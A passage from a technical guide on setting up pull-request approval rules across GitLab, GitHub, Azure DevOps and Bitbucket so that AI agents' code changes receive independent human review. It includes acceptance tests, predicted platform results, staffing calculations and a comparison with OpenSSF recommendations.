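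GitLab meets the first requirement only for agents that a person starts, so a company that uses scheduled automations should exclude from `reviewers` anyone who writes them. A company that often rebases branches could also run the check for independent approvals on GitLab. The check reads commit authors as well as committers, so it would still attribute the fix to Lee after Mina rebased it.

The check can't solve the last requirement, because an administrator who can lower the number of approvals can usually switch off the check too.

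### Seven acceptance tests

A test repository shows whether the settings work together as intended, which matters most where the vendor's documentation doesn't cover how they interact. Each test starts with a new pull request that the agent opened at Dana's request. The test numbers match the requirement numbers.

1. Dana approves the agent's change. The number of counting approvals stays at zero.
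2. Lee pushes a fix, Dana has the agent push again, and Lee approves. The number stays at zero.
3. Ravi and another developer, neither of them in security, approve. The merge stays blocked. On a second pull request, Ravi and Mina approve, and the merge becomes available.
4. Mina approves, and then Lee pushes a fix. The number returns to zero.
5. Mina and a service account approve. The merge stays blocked.
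6. The agent's account tries to push to `main` and to merge a pull request that nobody has approved. The platform refuses both.
7. An administrator of the test repository tries to lower the required number of approvals from two to one. The platform refuses.

The agent's second push in test 2 is essential, because GitHub and Azure DevOps could otherwise pass the test through their latest-pusher rules alone.

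The next table lists the predicted results with the company's own check switched off. Predictions marked "Documented" come from the vendor's documentation. Those marked "Observe" are inferences that only the test can confirm or refute.

| Test | GitLab | GitHub, with Copilot | Azure DevOps | Bitbucket Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requester | Pass, documented | Pass, documented | Probably fail, observe | Probably fail, observe |
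| 2. Committer | Pass, documented | Probably fail, observe | Unclear, observe | Probably fail, observe |
| 3. Two people, one from security | Pass, documented | Pass, observe the second half | Pass, observe the second half | Pass, observe the second half |
| 4. Stale approval | Pass, documented | Pass, documented | Pass, documented | Pass, documented |
| 5. Service account | Pass, documented | Pass, documented | Pass, documented | Probably fail, observe |
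| 6. Exemption | Pass, documented | Pass, documented | Pass, documented | Pass, documented |
| 7. Project administrator | Pass, documented | Probably pass, observe | Fail, documented | Fail, documented |

In the first test on GitHub, the tester should check how many approvals are still required, because GitHub lets Dana submit an approval that doesn't count. GitLab's result depends on who opened the pull request and who committed the agent's commits. Dana should appear in both roles, which are easy to check at the same time.

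Test 2 is hardest to predict on Azure DevOps. The rule on iterations requires approval from somebody besides Lee, but Microsoft doesn't say whether Lee's vote still counts toward the two approvals the policy requires. If it does, Lee and Mina can approve the change even though only one of them is independent of it.

After the first round, the administrator switches on the check for independent approvals and repeats tests 1, 2 and 5. The check doesn't change the platform's own approval count, which may still include Dana's or Lee's approval. In tests 1 and 2, Mina should therefore approve too, so that the count reaches two if it includes Dana's or Lee's approval. The test passes if the merge is still blocked.

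GitLab warns about rebases, so the company needs one extra test there. Mina rebases the branch after Lee's fix, and Lee then approves. If Lee's approval counts, the company needs the check, or a third approval, on GitLab too.

A company should repeat all seven tests when it changes agents, because a new agent may open pull requests under a different kind of account. It should also repeat them after upgrading a platform it hosts itself.

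### How many people the policy needs

Dana can't approve, and neither can anyone who has pushed a fix. In a team of *n* people where *c* colleagues have pushed fixes, *n* − 1 − *c* people can still approve. The policy requires two approvals, so the team needs at least *c* + 3 people.

| Team size | Eligible if nobody fixes the agent's code | Eligible after Lee's fix | Are two approvals possible? |
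|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes, but after the fix both people must be available |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | Yes |

A team member on holiday reduces the number of people who can approve, just as one who has pushed a fix does. In a team of four, two approvals become impossible once Lee has pushed a fix and one of the other two possible approvers is away. In a team of eight, this happens only once six people have pushed fixes or are away.

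For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose each person is away one day in ten, independently of the others, and any two eligible people could approve. A team of four would have enough approvers on 97% of days when nobody had fixed the agent's code. After Lee's fix, the figure falls to 81%, because both remaining people have to be at work (0.9 × 0.9). A team of eight would almost never have to wait, even after the fix.

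But one approval must come from security, and this can matter more than team size. If Mina is the only security engineer, a team of eight can't merge the change on the 10% of days when she is away. With a second security engineer who hasn't worked on the change, the team can merge it on about 99% of days. If Dana is the only security engineer, nobody can approve her agent's work for security.

When nobody can satisfy a rule, GitLab shows "Action required" if the rule comes from an approval policy, but "Auto approved" if it is an ordinary project rule, the only kind available on Premium. In a team of two on Premium, requiring two approvals may therefore protect the code less than requiring one. GitLab enforces the one-approval rule because Lee can satisfy it alone, but it may automatically approve the two-approval rule.

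Requiring more approvals in place of the check can also take more people than the policy needs. With four approvals required on Azure DevOps or Bitbucket, Dana, Lee and two others can approve a change that Lee has fixed, which is the four people the policy calls for. If nobody fixed the code, the policy calls for only three people, but the platform still requires a fourth approval. On Azure DevOps, a change that Lee pushed last takes five people, because Lee's vote doesn't count. A team of four would need everyone to approve every change the agent makes and would sometimes be unable to merge at all, so the check is worth writing for a team that size.

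A team of two should require one approval and drop the security requirement. Lee can then approve the work of Dana's agent as long as Lee reports bugs in comments and leaves the fixes to the agent. A team of three can require two approvals on the same condition. A team that needs a security engineer or a second approver can borrow one from another team, as Miami University's staff do.

### Comparison with OpenSSF's recommendations

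Two of OpenSSF's recommendations for source-control platforms apply directly to this policy. OpenSSF advises against letting GitHub Actions approve pull requests. It also advises against letting a pull request's owner approve it, which it rates as a medium risk.

All four configurations follow the recommendation on owners, but Azure DevOps and Bitbucket will probably fail the first acceptance test. On both, the agent's account owns the pull request, so Dana can approve her agent's work without breaking the rule as OpenSSF words it. An automated scan that checks only the self-approval setting would not detect this problem.

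The recommendation doesn't specify who the owner is when software opens the pull request at a person's request. Its short name could also mislead someone configuring agents, because the "review requester" it refers to is the person who asks for a review of the change, not the person who asked an agent to write it.

The recommendation on GitHub Actions comes closer to addressing service accounts, but a company could follow it and still let Copilot, another vendor's app or a bot user approve code. The `reviewers` group covers all these cases because it limits who may approve, regardless of which software submits the approval.

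OpenSSF's guidance would cover the main gap if it added one sentence saying that a person who asks software to make a change counts as the owner of that change. The severity rating should probably rise too. OpenSSF rates approval by GitHub Actions as the more serious risk, but either gap can let one person merge a change that nobody else has read.
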